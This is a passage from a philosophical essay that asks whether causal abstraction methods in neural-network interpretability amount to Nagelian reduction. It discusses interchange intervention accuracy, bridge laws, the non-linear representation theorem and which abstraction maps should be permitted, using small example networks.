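The larger network of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues benefits from a similar assumption, because it handles only three shapes, each encoded as a pair of numbers. If we measure the distance between two shapes by adding the gaps in their two numbers, the printed codes give distances of 1.30, 1.58 and 1.62. The largest is only 1.24 times the smallest, so the original law holds at any weight close to 1. It might fail if a new shape were added. With a weight of 0.99 and a fourth shape whose code is only 0.005 away from an old one, the network will sometimes answer no when both pairs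 differ.

### What an average score leaves out

Most networks are too large for anyone to derive a corrected law, so researchers measure how closely the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a general measure called approximate transformation. The researcher chooses a function that compares the network's final state, converted by the abstraction map, with the state the algorithm reaches. The researcher also chooses a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic, such as the average, that combines the comparisons into a single number. The algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction if this number passes a chosen cutoff. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case that compares only outputs and takes the average.

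Their example compares a model that adds whole numbers with a simpler one that adds only tens. The map rounds every number down to the nearest ten. For 12 + 25, the detailed model gives 37, which rounds down to 30, and the simpler model adds 10 and 20 and also gets 30. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simpler model still gets 30. If all final digits are equally likely, the average error is 4.5.

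The average error is 4.5, but each individual error is either 10 or zero. It is 10 exactly when the final digits add up to ten or more, which happens in 45 per cent of cases. This rule is a corrected law, and it shows where the simpler model fails. Neither the average nor the simpler model contains this information, because the map discards the final digits. In the equality network, the sizes of the differences play the same role as the final digits here.

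The average also depends on which cases the researcher tests. Suppose each pair in the equality task matches half the time, and otherwise consists of two random numbers between 0 and 1. Both pairs differ in a quarter of the trials, and the ratio exceeds 199 in about 0.67 per cent of those, so the network and the original algorithm agree in 99.83 per cent of all trials. Replacing one pair's activations with those from another random input gives the same figure, because the two differences are still independent. A sample of 1,000 trials would contain no failures about one time in five.

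Now suppose that the objects in the second pair, when they aren't identical, differ by a random amount up to 0.001. The network then gives the wrong answer in about 81 per cent of the trials in which both pairs differ, and the overall score falls to about 80 per cent, although neither the network nor the algorithm has changed. Someone could have calculated this drop from the corrected law, but not from the score of 99.83 per cent alone.

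Networks with quite different faults can get the same score. A network that went wrong whenever the first object was between 0.5000 and 0.5017 would also score 99.83 per cent in the original test, but it would have no special difficulty with near-duplicates.

In 2019 Beckers and colleagues proposed measuring the largest distance over all the interventions instead of the average, so that common successes can't hide rare failures. For the equality network, this measure would show complete disagreement in at least one case. That is a useful warning, but the measure locates the failures no better than the average does, and it doesn't distinguish a network that fails once from one that fails everywhere.

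The two conditions on strong analogy are qualitative, and people can disagree about which terms are essential. Interchange accuracy is precise and easy to compare across algorithms, but the cutoff is arbitrary. Researchers can also compute it without explaining why the network and the algorithm disagree on some trials, whereas nobody can judge a corrected theory without first stating it. For Alpaca's price task, nobody has a law that separates the trials that fail from those that succeed. Until someone finds one, the shortfall in accuracy is better described as unexplained error than as a correction of the algorithm.

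### Does evidence for the network support the algorithm?

Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2011), in *Confirmation and reduction*, use probabilities to analyse their claim that a reduction lets evidence pass between theories. They define evidence as confirming a theory if it makes the theory more probable. They link the reducing theory to its restricted version, that version to the corrected theory, and the corrected theory to the original. If each theory in this chain makes the next more probable, evidence for the reducing theory also confirms the original.

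Tešić agrees that evidence should pass between the theories but objects to the treatment of the bridge law. The 2011 analysis treats the bridge law as a background assumption and gives the corrected theory probability 1 if the restricted version is true and 0 if it is false. Each then entails the other, so the mechanical equation would reduce to the gas law and vice versa. The two must also be equally probable, which seems unlikely because they rest on different assumptions.

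His remedy is to treat the bridge law as a separate claim with its own probability, $\beta$. The corrected theory is certain if the restricted version and the bridge law are both true. Otherwise it has some probability $q$ between 0 and 1, probably a low one. The restricted version now makes the corrected theory more probable by

$$\big[\beta + (1 - \beta)q\big] - q = \beta(1 - q).$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the increase is 0.81. If scientists are half as confident in the bridge law, the increase is half as large. This agrees with a conjecture, which Tešić attributes to Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues, that a less probable bridge law transmits less support. For a network, $\beta$ would be the confidence that the abstraction map is right.

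The last link in the chain, where the 2011 analysis assumes that the corrected theory makes the original more probable, is harder to defend. The assumption is trivially true in the gas example, where the two are the same law. But the corrected law for the equality network contradicts the original when $a = 1$ and $b = 0.004$. If the corrected law is true, the original law for real-valued objects is false and has probability zero. Evidence for the network's weights would then count against the original under the chain's rules.

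The obvious repair is to change which claim receives the support. "The answer is yes exactly when the pairs are alike, except where both differ and the ratio exceeds 199" follows from the corrected law, so it receives all of the law's support. A vaguer claim, such as "the original law is approximately true", may also gain support, but only once someone specifies a range of inputs and an acceptable error. The corrected law contains the information needed to state either claim.

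The same qualification applies to consistency, the other main aim of reduction in the generalized model. If the reducing theory and the bridge laws are consistent with each other, a corrected theory that follows from them is also consistent with them, but the original theory may still contradict them.

### Exact algorithms and mistakes

An exact algorithm is always available, because every network is an abstraction of itself. But that abstraction doesn't help researchers understand the network, so they have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. For the equality network the choice is easy, since the exact algorithm is hardly longer than the original. But a trained network may have many unrelated exceptions, and an algorithm that listed them all would be accurate but almost as hard to read as the weights.

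Researchers can also combine simple algorithms, using each one only where it works. For the equality network, they would use the original algorithm outside the wedges and one that always returns "no" inside them. Together, the two algorithms reproduce the corrected law exactly. A more cautious researcher could use only the original algorithm and make no claim about the wedges, which would give perfect agreement on 99.83 per cent of the trials in the first test above.

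Interventions complicate this approach. Suppose the differences in the base input are 0.01 and 0.004, and the first pair of the source input differs by 1. The base lies outside the wedges, so a rule based only on the base input would choose the original algorithm. But replacing the first pair's activations with those from the source makes the ratio 250, and the network outputs no. The rule for choosing between algorithms must therefore use the values after the intervention, which makes it part of the causal model that researchers have to test.

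Geiger, Harding and Icard give a different reason, based on representation, for sometimes preferring an inexact algorithm. On the account they adopt, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. They imagine a network that the equality algorithm fits almost perfectly. One pair of unequal objects puts the rest of the network into the state that equal objects normally produce, and the network gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to explain this as the network misrepresenting the pair as equal.

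However, someone could change the algorithm so that its variable for this pair takes the value "same" on exactly that input. The altered algorithm fits the network perfectly, and by Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition it is the one the network strictly implements. But under the altered algorithm, the variable has the correct value, so the network has made no mistake. We can say the network made a mistake only if we give priority to the simpler algorithm, even though it is less accurate.

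They tentatively suggest two reasons for doing so. First, the network may belong to a larger system that treats wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them, so that the simpler algorithm is an ideal the network moves towards. Training seems to be a clear example while it lasts. Second, a general habit of ascribing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. The equality network gives little support to the second reason, at least for near-duplicates, because the corrected law predicts its answers perfectly and the original does not. The first reason doesn't apply to it either, because its weights were set by hand and nothing corrects them. The original algorithm has priority here only because its designers built the network to carry it out.

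When a network departs from the algorithm proposed for it, that can be a reason to correct the algorithm or to retrain the network. The original algorithm is still useful for identifying the network's wrong answers, and the corrected one for predicting when they will occur. A physicist has no similar reason to keep the uncorrected gas law, because a real gas's departures from it aren't errors.

Even with the original algorithm as the standard, the equality network's mistake differs slightly from the one that Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine. Its hidden neurons represent the second pair correctly, but the network goes wrong when it combines the two differences. When the second pair differs by 0.004, $h_3$ and $h_4$ are unequal, so $B_2$ correctly has the value "different" under the original map. The later layers then produce the wrong answer if the first pair differs by 1, but the right one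 if it differs by 0.5, which is only 125 times the second difference. No fixed threshold for $B_2$ could account for both answers.

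## What justifies the map

The equality network represents the second pair correctly only if $h_3$ and $h_4$ stand for what the map assigns to them. Nagel asked whether the postulate about temperature was a convention or a matter of fact, and later allowed that a bridge law might state an identity. An abstraction map could also be a convention, a factual claim or a statement of identity.

### Convention, fact or identity

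The argument that the map is a convention starts from the researcher's choices of algorithm, layer, number of axes for each variable and class of permitted translations. A rule then assigns values to the activations. No measurement determines that rotations should be permitted and curved maps forbidden, and a colleague who permits both can still agree about every weight and activation.

But once researchers have made these choices, the intervention test determines the score. Under rotations, the algorithm with two equalities scored higher than the one that stores the first object, although both solve the task. This is the best reason to treat a map as an empirical hypothesis, though someone who favours the lower-scoring algorithm can always attribute the result to the use of rotations.

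The identity reading is simpler for networks than for minds. Hardly anyone would take the position of Fodor's dualist about a network, because a sameness variable in a network can only be some state of the activations. If it is the state of an eight-axis subspace, we need no further explanation of why changing the subspace changes the variable. However, the identity would hold only for that one network.

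The identity reading also implies that two separate subspaces can't both be the variable, even if they pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of the same network, and that several algorithms can align with one network. So the identity reading, and to some extent the factual one, depends on how hard it is to find a map that passes the tests.

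### Any algorithm, given enough freedom

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any neural network if the invertible map on each layer can be chosen without restriction. The result covers all interventions that use values the algorithm and network reach on some input, or after earlier interventions of the same kind.

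| Assumption | Grounds for accepting it |
|---|---|
| One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ends | True of texts and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers |
| Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer | Holds with probability 1 for randomly initialised transformers, ignoring rounding |
| Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models in practice |
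| The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare one in each layer | Modern networks are very large |
| The network solves the task | Few people would look for the algorithm in a network that fails |

Under the last assumption, "any algorithm" in the slogan means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network when nobody intervenes. The second assumption doesn't hold for every network. In the small hand-made equality network, for example, the first layer has the same activations whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1), so no map can recover the first object from that layer.

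The "and" network described earlier is small enough to illustrate the proof. Its two hidden neurons rotate the inputs, and it outputs true when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. A roundabout algorithm for the same task sets $V$ to 1 if the inputs differ and to 0 if they match, then outputs true if $V$ is 0 and the first input is 1.

We can number the hidden states for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. The map gives each state two new coordinates, both equal to its number, so the third state becomes (3, 3). The first coordinate stands for $V$, which is 0 when the coordinate is 1 or 4, and 1 when it is 2 or 3. The second coordinate doesn't stand for any variable, but it records the input.

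An interchange intervention combines the source's first coordinate with the base's second. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), the result is (1, 3). No input produces this combination, so the map may assign it to any hidden state not already assigned. With $V = 0$ and a first input of 1, the algorithm outputs true. We therefore let (1, 3) stand for the hidden state $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, where the sum is 2 and the network also outputs true.

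Of the twelve mixed combinations, the algorithm outputs true for three and false for nine, so we assign those three to free states above the threshold and the other nine to free states below it. We can extend this assignment to an invertible map of the whole plane. Under this map, the network and the algorithm agree on all sixteen trials. No rotation could achieve this, because in the trial just described, exchanging one rotated axis never raises the sum above 1.35.

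Sutter and colleagues apply the same idea to infinite lists of inputs and to algorithms with many steps. Because a network's output changes continuously with its activations, any state that clearly leads to a given answer is surrounded by a region of states that lead to the same answer. That region has more than enough points for all the mixed combinations.

The network contributes very little to this agreement, since it only has to keep its inputs apart and be able to produce each answer. We took the answers for the twelve mixed combinations from the algorithm and wrote them into the map. A derivation with this map as its bridge law would be valid but close to deriving the algorithm from itself. The generalized Nagel-Schaffner model rules out auxiliary assumptions that entail the reduced theory on their own, and cases like this suggest a similar rule for bridge laws. Nagel's complaint about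 "dead wood" also applies, since nothing supports the map apart from the algorithm it helps to derive.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality and tried maps of increasing power. The simplest assigned groups of neurons to variables, and these generally scored worst. The next were linear maps of the kind used in distributed alignment search. The most powerful were reversible neural networks, which can bend the activation space in complicated ways, but only through steps that can each be undone.

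| Network and algorithm | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained equality network, both equalities | Falls substantially in the third layer | Near-perfect in all three layers |
| Trained equality network, first object stored | About 50% | About 50% |
| Untrained equality network, both equalities | Lower than with the strongest non-linear map | Over 80% in the first layer |
| Untrained language models, name task | Well short of perfect | Near 100% |

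The first row undermines a finding about location. Under rotations, the two equalities seemed to be available early in the network and gone by the third layer. This pattern disappears under stronger maps, so the finding that "the variable is in the first layer" depended partly on what a rotation can extract.

In the name task, a language model completes a short text that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm uses its one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose creators released copies saved at many stages of training. The models tested had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest (160 million and 410 million) learned the task.

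The non-linear map matched the algorithm to models of every size, including the two that never learned the task. It also scored perfectly on all of them before any training. Scores for the two small models were lower after training, which Sutter and colleagues tentatively attribute to activations crowding into a few directions, making the information harder to extract.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. When base and source are the same input, an invertible map restores the original activations, so an untrained model gives its own answer, right or wrong. When they differ, the exchange can create a new combination, which the map can send to activations that produce the right name. A perfect score on an untrained model therefore mostly measures what the map has learned.

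Linear maps distinguished trained models from untrained ones much better than non-linear maps did. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map was near-perfect from the start of training, and one- and two-layer maps became perfect as training went on. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe in linear encoding, but that they can't support the belief with an argument. They also found linear maps that scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

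In their reply to the theorem, Geiger, Harding and Icard write that the interventions needed in these experiments were strikingly hard to identify and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This fits only the algorithm that stores the first object, which stayed near 50 per cent. Even for that algorithm, further experiments suggested that the hidden layers encoded the object but that the reversible network was too small to use it. For the other algorithms, the interventions were easy enough to learn that an untrained network could pass. The difficulty of finding a bad map is therefore weaker protection than their summary implies.

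### A circuit with an idle part

Even a simple map can mislead. The two-variable circuit from the discussion of translation, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call $\mathcal{M}^*$, needs only one unusual step in its translation. If $D_1$ is the first comparison and $D_2$ is the answer, the translation sets $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$.

Suppose the base is (0, 0, 0, 1), where the first pair matches and the second differs, and the source is (0, 1, 0, 0), where the first pair differs. On the base, the circuit has $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$, so it answers no. In the algorithm, the interchange changes $B_1$ from 1 to 0. $B_2$ is already 0, so the answer becomes yes. In the circuit, the base state translates to $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, and the interchange changes $B_1$ to 0. Translating back gives $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$, so the circuit also answers yes. It will pass every other interchange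 too, because translating back sets $D_2$ to 1 exactly when $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

Yet nothing in the circuit reads $D_1$. The circuit computes $D_2$ directly from the four inputs. If we hold $D_1$ at 0 and leave everything else alone, the answer in the example stays no. We could remove $D_1$ and no answer would change. But according to the algorithm, the circuit compares the first pair and then uses the result. The two agree under intervention only because the translation changes $D_2$ whenever it changes $B_1$.

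Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that many people will feel that the circuit does not really implement the algorithm. They also point out a difficulty in saying where the circuit represents the first comparison. In their view, the representation can't be understood as a set of the circuit's states, only in terms of the operations that produce it. This is awkward for the identity reading, since an operation on a circuit is not a state that a variable could be identical to. (The operation they print for setting $B_1$ to 0 is the one for setting it to 1, but this doesn't affect the example.)

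They nevertheless accept both the permissive definition and the theorem. If explaining something means knowing how to control it and what would happen if things were different, they argue, a map that passes every test looks impeccable. With it, we can work out what to do to the network to get the effect of any change in the algorithm, and we can change one variable without disturbing the rest. They compare the theorem to results such as Conant and Ashby's of 1970, in which a system's success at a task implies something about its inside. Read this way, the proof shows how to control a network in the terms of whatever algorithm we like.

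The "and" network shows that this control can amount to little. To find the activations that correspond to setting $V$ to 0, we had to work out what the algorithm would answer and then look for activations that made the network give that answer. Anyone who can set a network's activations at will can already make it give a chosen answer without any algorithm, so the map only adds labels to an ability we already had.

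### Older complaints about arbitrary links

Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem decades ago. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that if a system implements a program whenever its successive states can be mapped to the program's successive states, almost anything implements almost any program. Chalmers (1996) replied that the mapping must also break each state into parts and preserve the causal relations between them. Many thought this reply settled the matter. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the maps it supplies preserve causal relations between parts, provided we can choose the parts freely.

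In 1967, Schaffner raised the corresponding objection to an account on which one theory reduces to another if the second can supply models with the same structure as the first's. He pointed out that hydrodynamics and the theory of heat can share a formal structure, although neither reduces to the other. Ulises Moulines, who helped develop a later account of this kind, thought that a mapping between whole structures leaves out an ontological link, a statement of how the things in one theory's domain are related to the things in the other's.

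In the construction for the "and" network, the abstraction map provides an ontological link in form only. Like other abstraction maps, it links two descriptions of the same network and specifies which activations belong to which variable. This is the sort of thing Moulines wanted, and it makes the map look better than Schaffner's example. But each new coordinate identifies the entire hidden state, so matching $V$ to the first coordinate gives almost no information about where $V$ is.

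Jaegwon Kim objects that bridge laws themselves need explaining. In Lorenzetti's account, Kim considers a law stating that someone is in pain if and only if a certain neural state occurs. Even if the law is true, we can still ask why pain goes with that state instead of another, or why an itch doesn't go with it. Anyone who uses the law in a derivation has assumed what most needed explaining. Other philosophers have since restated this as a general objection to Nagelian reduction, that bridge laws are unexplained auxiliary premises.

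Lorenzetti extends the complaint to accounts that rely on mathematical mappings and calls the resulting problem the justification gap. We need a reason to believe a bridge law, and a reason to count one mapping as a reduction when countless others are not. He argues that Nagel's readings do not supply such a reason by themselves, since treating the link as a convention avoids the question and appealing to meaning requires a theory of what the terms mean.

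A subtler problem with the factual reading is that nobody can directly test whether temperature and mean kinetic energy are interchangeable. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann say that in practice physicists start with both theories and look for the bridge law that makes the derivation work. Lorenzetti replies that if the law has no other support, it is ad hoc and reduction becomes trivial. An unrestricted search for an abstraction map is a very clear case of this, because the optimiser starts with the network and the algorithm and searches for any map that connects them.

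### Does a functional role pick out the right map?

Lorenzetti's remedy is functionalism, the view that to be a certain thing is to play a certain role. Following Kim, he divides reduction into two steps. The first is to define the higher-level quantity by its role in its own theory, and the second is to find a quantity in the lower-level theory that plays that role. For example, temperature might be defined as whatever is proportional to a gas's pressure times its volume. In kinetic theory, mean kinetic energy is proportional to this product, so it plays the role of temperature. The bridge law is then not an extra assumption, because it follows from the definition and the two equations. Kim saw functional reduction as an alternative to Nagel's model, but Lorenzetti thinks Nagelian reduction is a special case of functional reduction once its bridge laws are justified in this way.

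The remedy at first seems to suit neural networks well, because a variable of an algorithm has no nature beyond its role. $B_1$ is whatever depends on the first pair and affects the answer in certain ways, and an interchange test checks for that dependence and that effect. If a subspace passes, a functionalist can say that it is $B_1$, which answers Kim's question about why the subspace and the variable occur together.

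The theorem turns this advantage into a difficulty. If we may choose any map, the network contains variables that play all the roles in each of many incompatible algorithms. The "and" network would contain one variable that copies the first input and another that records whether the inputs differ, each with the right effects under its own map. Functionalism would justify both links equally, because it requires only that a candidate play the right role, and too many candidates do.

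The gas case has a milder form of this problem. $PV$ is proportional to itself, so it meets the definition of temperature just given at least as well as kinetic energy does. We can rule it out by adding more of temperature's role to the definition. If we put one litre of a gas in contact with two litres of the same gas at the same pressure, and no heat flows between them, they have the same temperature and mean kinetic energy per molecule, but $PV$ is twice as large in the second sample. Lorenzetti takes the gas law to define temperature only for the sake of argument, and he says the remedy works only if the chosen role captures at least part of what the quantity is.

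With an unrestricted map, requiring a candidate to fill more of the role does not help in the same way. Even if we demanded agreement on every listed input and every combination of interchange interventions, the theorem guarantees that a suitable map would exist. Kinetic energy must be a respectable candidate for another reason. Physicists defined it from mass and speed before they asked whether it behaved like temperature, and they couldn't adjust the definition afterwards to improve the fit. The coordinate for $V$ in the "and" network, by contrast, is defined only by the role we wanted it to play.

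So functionalism can close the justification gap for a network only if something else limits the candidates first. Lorenzetti's claim about gases is no stronger, since he presents functionalism as the best available solution and leaves open whether there are others.

### Limits on the permitted maps

Most researchers already impose a limit by using only linear maps. This excludes the construction for the "and" network and the translation of $\mathcal{M}^*$, which has to test whether two values are equal. The limit is convenient, but it also has some justification, because each layer begins by multiplying activations by weights and adding the results, so in a single step it can pick up information that lies along a direction. Neuroscientists often use linear maps for similar reasons, although Geiger, Harding and Icard report that some of them consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and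 others too restrictive.

A linear map can still mislead. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that exchanging a subspace can change a network's behaviour by switching on a pathway the network wasn't using. Suppose one neuron is 1 when some property is present and −1 when it isn't, but nothing reads this neuron. A second neuron affects the answer but is zero on every normal input. If the base is in the state (−1, 0) and the source is in the state (1, 0), exchanging only the diagonal axis that mixes the two neurons equally gives (0, 1). The second neuron is now active, and the answer may change just as if the diagonal axis carried the property. Much as in $\mathcal{M}^*$, one part holds information and another has effects, but here a simple rotation joins them. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating maps and that they depend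 on how one defines causation.

Allowing only linear maps can also exclude too much. Besides the recurrent networks that code position by size, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear subspace can contain a circle, so these findings don't refute every version of the linear hypothesis, but they make it harder to say what a linear map of one variable should look like. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps when they have good reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise to trade accuracy against complexity.

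Researchers have not agreed on how to make that trade. They faced the same choice with classifiers that read properties off activations, and proposed penalties for memorising, curves that plot accuracy against complexity, and measures of description length. None of these ended the debate. Description length does at least show what is wrong with the map for the "and" network. A rotation of two neurons can be described by one number, the angle. The map for the "and" network needs twelve entries, one for each mixed combination, and would need 6,480 for a task with 81 inputs, even though the algorithm it is supposed to reveal can be stated in one sentence.

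A limit might also come from metaphysics. Godfrey-Smith (2009) discusses whether the physical states that a mapping groups together must be natural, meaning that they have something real in common. Such a requirement would probably exclude the list of twelve entries. It is less clear whether it would exclude rotations. An axis that mixes 16 neurons seems less natural than a single neuron, but in the trained equality network only the mixed axes gave a perfect score.

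Other philosophers, such as Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla, would first settle what the parts of a system represent and then accept only maps that respect this. This approach gives a plausible result for $\mathcal{M}^*$. $D_1$ carries information about the first pair, but the circuit never uses it, so $D_1$ doesn't represent the comparison by the criteria that Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt. They themselves reach a more generous conclusion because they count the operation on both variables as the representation. The disagreement shows how hard it is to settle what the parts represent without relying on a map. Most theories explain what an internal state represents partly by its causal role, and we may need a map to find that role.

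All of these limits require some interest beyond control over the given inputs, and Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest prediction. They say that if we cared only about a single list of inputs and a single network at a single moment, it would be hard to ask for more than the permissive definition gives. But we usually see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, we may train it further, and we often have only a vague idea of what counts as the same task, so an algorithm is useful if it helps us predict the cases we haven't seen.

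Unseen cases are a serious test because the researcher must fix the map before seeing them. The theorem shows that a map exists for every list of inputs, but a map built for one part of the list may not suit the rest. In the name task, the learned non-linear maps did well on new prompts drawn in the same way as the training prompts, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained the map with one set of people's names and tested it with another. The map apparently depended on the particular names, whereas the algorithm's variable concerns only their order. Testing on a random held-out share of the data would not have revealed this.

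Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to the behaviour of language models, using only linear maps to locate variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that the located variables helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, including versions on which other prediction methods could fail. In the price task, for instance, one can state the amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. This doesn't affect whether one number lies between two others, but a model might not process the prompt as the same kind of question. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new prompt to the algorithm they already used.

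A researcher who has fixed the subspace for "the price is above the lower bound" on dollar prompts can check whether it takes the right value on a prompt in lira, and can expect the model to make a mistake if it doesn't. This test can support the factual reading in a way that a high interchange score on the original prompts cannot. Favouring one algorithm over another would also require comparing maps for its rivals, since two algorithms that share a variable may predict the same successes.

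Geiger, Harding and Icard expect a map to carry over to new inputs only if it uses parts native to the way the system works, and they think finding such parts will require knowing how the system learns. On this view, restricting maps to linear ones has no special justification. The restriction may suit one kind of network and one family of tasks but not a brain.

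## Whether abstraction is reduction or something weaker

Even if a researcher finds a map that uses parts native to the network and carries over to new inputs, it is unclear what relation the map establishes between the network and the algorithm. The relation could be a Nagelian reduction, a mathematical reduction of one model to another, a partial reduction, or mere implementation, which need not explain anything.

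### One network and the idea of a law

The case for Nagelian reduction is strongest in the hand-made equality network. Its equations, together with the bridge laws, entail all three of the algorithm's laws. Where the law for the answer fails on other inputs, we can derive a corrected version. The obvious objection is that Nagel wrote about theories made up of laws, while a set of weights describes only one network.

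An example from physics partly answers this objection. Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared applies only to the Earth, yet Nagel counted its derivation from Newton's theory as a reduction. The derivation combines a general law with facts about the Earth. Newton's theory gives an acceleration of $GM/R^2$ at the surface of a planet with mass $M$ and radius $R$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, and the Earth's mass and radius make this about 9.8. The description of a network also combines a general rule, that each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum, with particular facts, the weights, which correspond to the Earth's mass and radius. The law $C = [B_1 = B_2]$ then has roughly the status of Galileo's law, because it is local but covers inputs and interventions that nobody has tried.

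The parallel is incomplete because Newton's law of gravitation could have turned out false, whereas the rule for a neuron is part of the definition of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation as a relation between two abstract objects, namely two causal models. The derivation is therefore mathematical, and the empirical question is whether some physical system fits the low-level model. A computer running a trained network almost certainly does, apart from rounding and hardware faults. For a brain, establishing this fit is probably the hardest part. The derived law also applies to every copy of the weights, so a law about "one network" may cover thousands of machines.

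One derivation can even cover infinitely many networks. We can multiply the equality network's first-layer weights by any positive number $c$ and replace 0.99 with any weight $w$ such that $0 \le w < 1$. For binary inputs, the sum before the last ReLU is then 0 if both pairs match, $c(1 - w)$ if only one does and $-2cw$ if neither does. The answers are still yes, no and yes, and the same bridge laws work. Trained networks are less uniform. Nearly half the networks that learned to combine permutations departed from the proposed algorithm, so a law about that class would need a condition that separates them from the rest.

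The algorithm may also apply beyond any family of networks. Psychologists use the hierarchical equality task to study abstract thought, and Geiger, Harding and Icard report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not shown success. If the algorithm is a theory of how any creature or machine solves the task, deriving it from one kind of network reduces only part of the theory.

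*Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction* (Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, 2011) examines this problem for the special sciences. A one-way link, such as "any human brain in this state is in pain", is enough to explain particular cases of pain but not to derive a general law about it, because pain in other animals may have a different physical basis. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim therefore proposed local reductions, such as one for pain in humans and another for pain in octopuses. Esfeld and colleagues object that concepts like "pain in humans" don't belong to the vocabulary of psychology, and that dividing pain up this way loses what the cases have in common. Kim himself concluded that a property with many different physical forms is "disqualified as a useful scientific property".

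Their remedy is to divide the higher-level kind into functional subtypes, each of which covers the same cases as one physical type. The equality networks suggest how this might work. Networks with different values of $w$ tolerate different ratios between the two differences, and without mentioning neurons, we can describe these as different ways of judging sameness. But no such description separates a network with $c = 1$ from one with $c = 2$, since they always give the same answers. This isn't a problem here because a single formula covers every value of $c$, but a network and a child's brain probably share no such formula.

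The equality network also has a little of the unification Nagel wanted, because the same equations account for the right answers on clear cases, the wrong answers on near-duplicates and the effects of interventions. This is modest compared with what statistical mechanics unifies.

A more serious difficulty is that the word "reduce" normally implies that one side is more basic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but some abstractions run both ways. In the equality network, the derivation runs only one way, because the algorithm and the bridge laws are compatible with many values of $c$ and $w$ and so don't entail the network's equations. The translation of the circuit $\mathcal{M}^*$, however, keeps $D_1$ (the first comparison) and replaces $D_2$ (the answer) with $[D_1 = D_2]$, and applying the same step again restores the original variables. If we permit this translation,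 the circuit implements the algorithm and the algorithm implements the circuit, so treating implementation as reduction would make each reduce to the other.

### Maps between models

Some philosophers think of theories as families of models and define reduction without requiring that one theory's sentences be derived from another's. In 1967 Patrick Suppes suggested that many people would accept a reduction of psychology to physiology if, for any model of a psychological theory, one could construct an isomorphic model within physiology. Two models are isomorphic if their elements match one to one and stand in the same relations.

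Schaffner criticised this account for letting in arbitrary cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also argued that every Nagelian reduction is a reduction in Suppes's sense. Isomorphism is also too strict in another respect. In the equality network, the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ has three possible states and $B_1$ has two, so they match one to one only after we group (1, 0) with (0, 1). Later accounts allow for this with maps that can take many states to one.

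Lorenzetti quotes an account of this kind that David Wallace published in 2022. Wallace requires, roughly, a map from the lower-level state space to the higher-level one that "commutes with the dynamics". The map must also preserve any structures that both theories interpret in the same way, such as spacetime. A state space is the set of states a system could be in, and the dynamics are the rules that take one state to the next. If $U$ is the lower-level rule and $V$ the higher-level one, a map $f$ commutes with them when

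$$f(U(x)) = V(f(x))$$

for every state $x$. We can let the detailed system run and then simplify the result, or simplify first and run the simpler theory, and we end up in the same place.

This account is based on a "math-first" view of physics. Wallace (2021), in *Stating structural realism*, holds that the content of a physical theory lies primarily in its mathematical structure and in how that structure represents physical systems, not in a collection of sentences. This view suits neural networks well because researchers already have the equations that define them.

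The condition for an exact transformation looks very similar:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Both equations compare two routes to the same high-level state. Wallace's requirement about shared structures also has a counterpart, because the inputs and answers must be defined the same way for the network and the algorithm. But the exact transformation also covers what happens when someone overrides the rules, and it needs the additional map $\omega$ to match operations on the network with operations on the algorithm.

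This makes less difference in mechanics than in neural networks. In mechanics, any combination of positions and momenta is a possible starting state, so Wallace's equation already applies to states that have never occurred. In a network, the input determines the hidden activations, and most combinations of them never arise unless someone intervenes. The algorithm for the number-comparing network satisfies Wallace's equation in every state that an input can produce, but the equation can fail when an interchange intervention gives the hidden neurons the values they would have on a different input. Interventions therefore extend the test to states that the network would not reach by itself.

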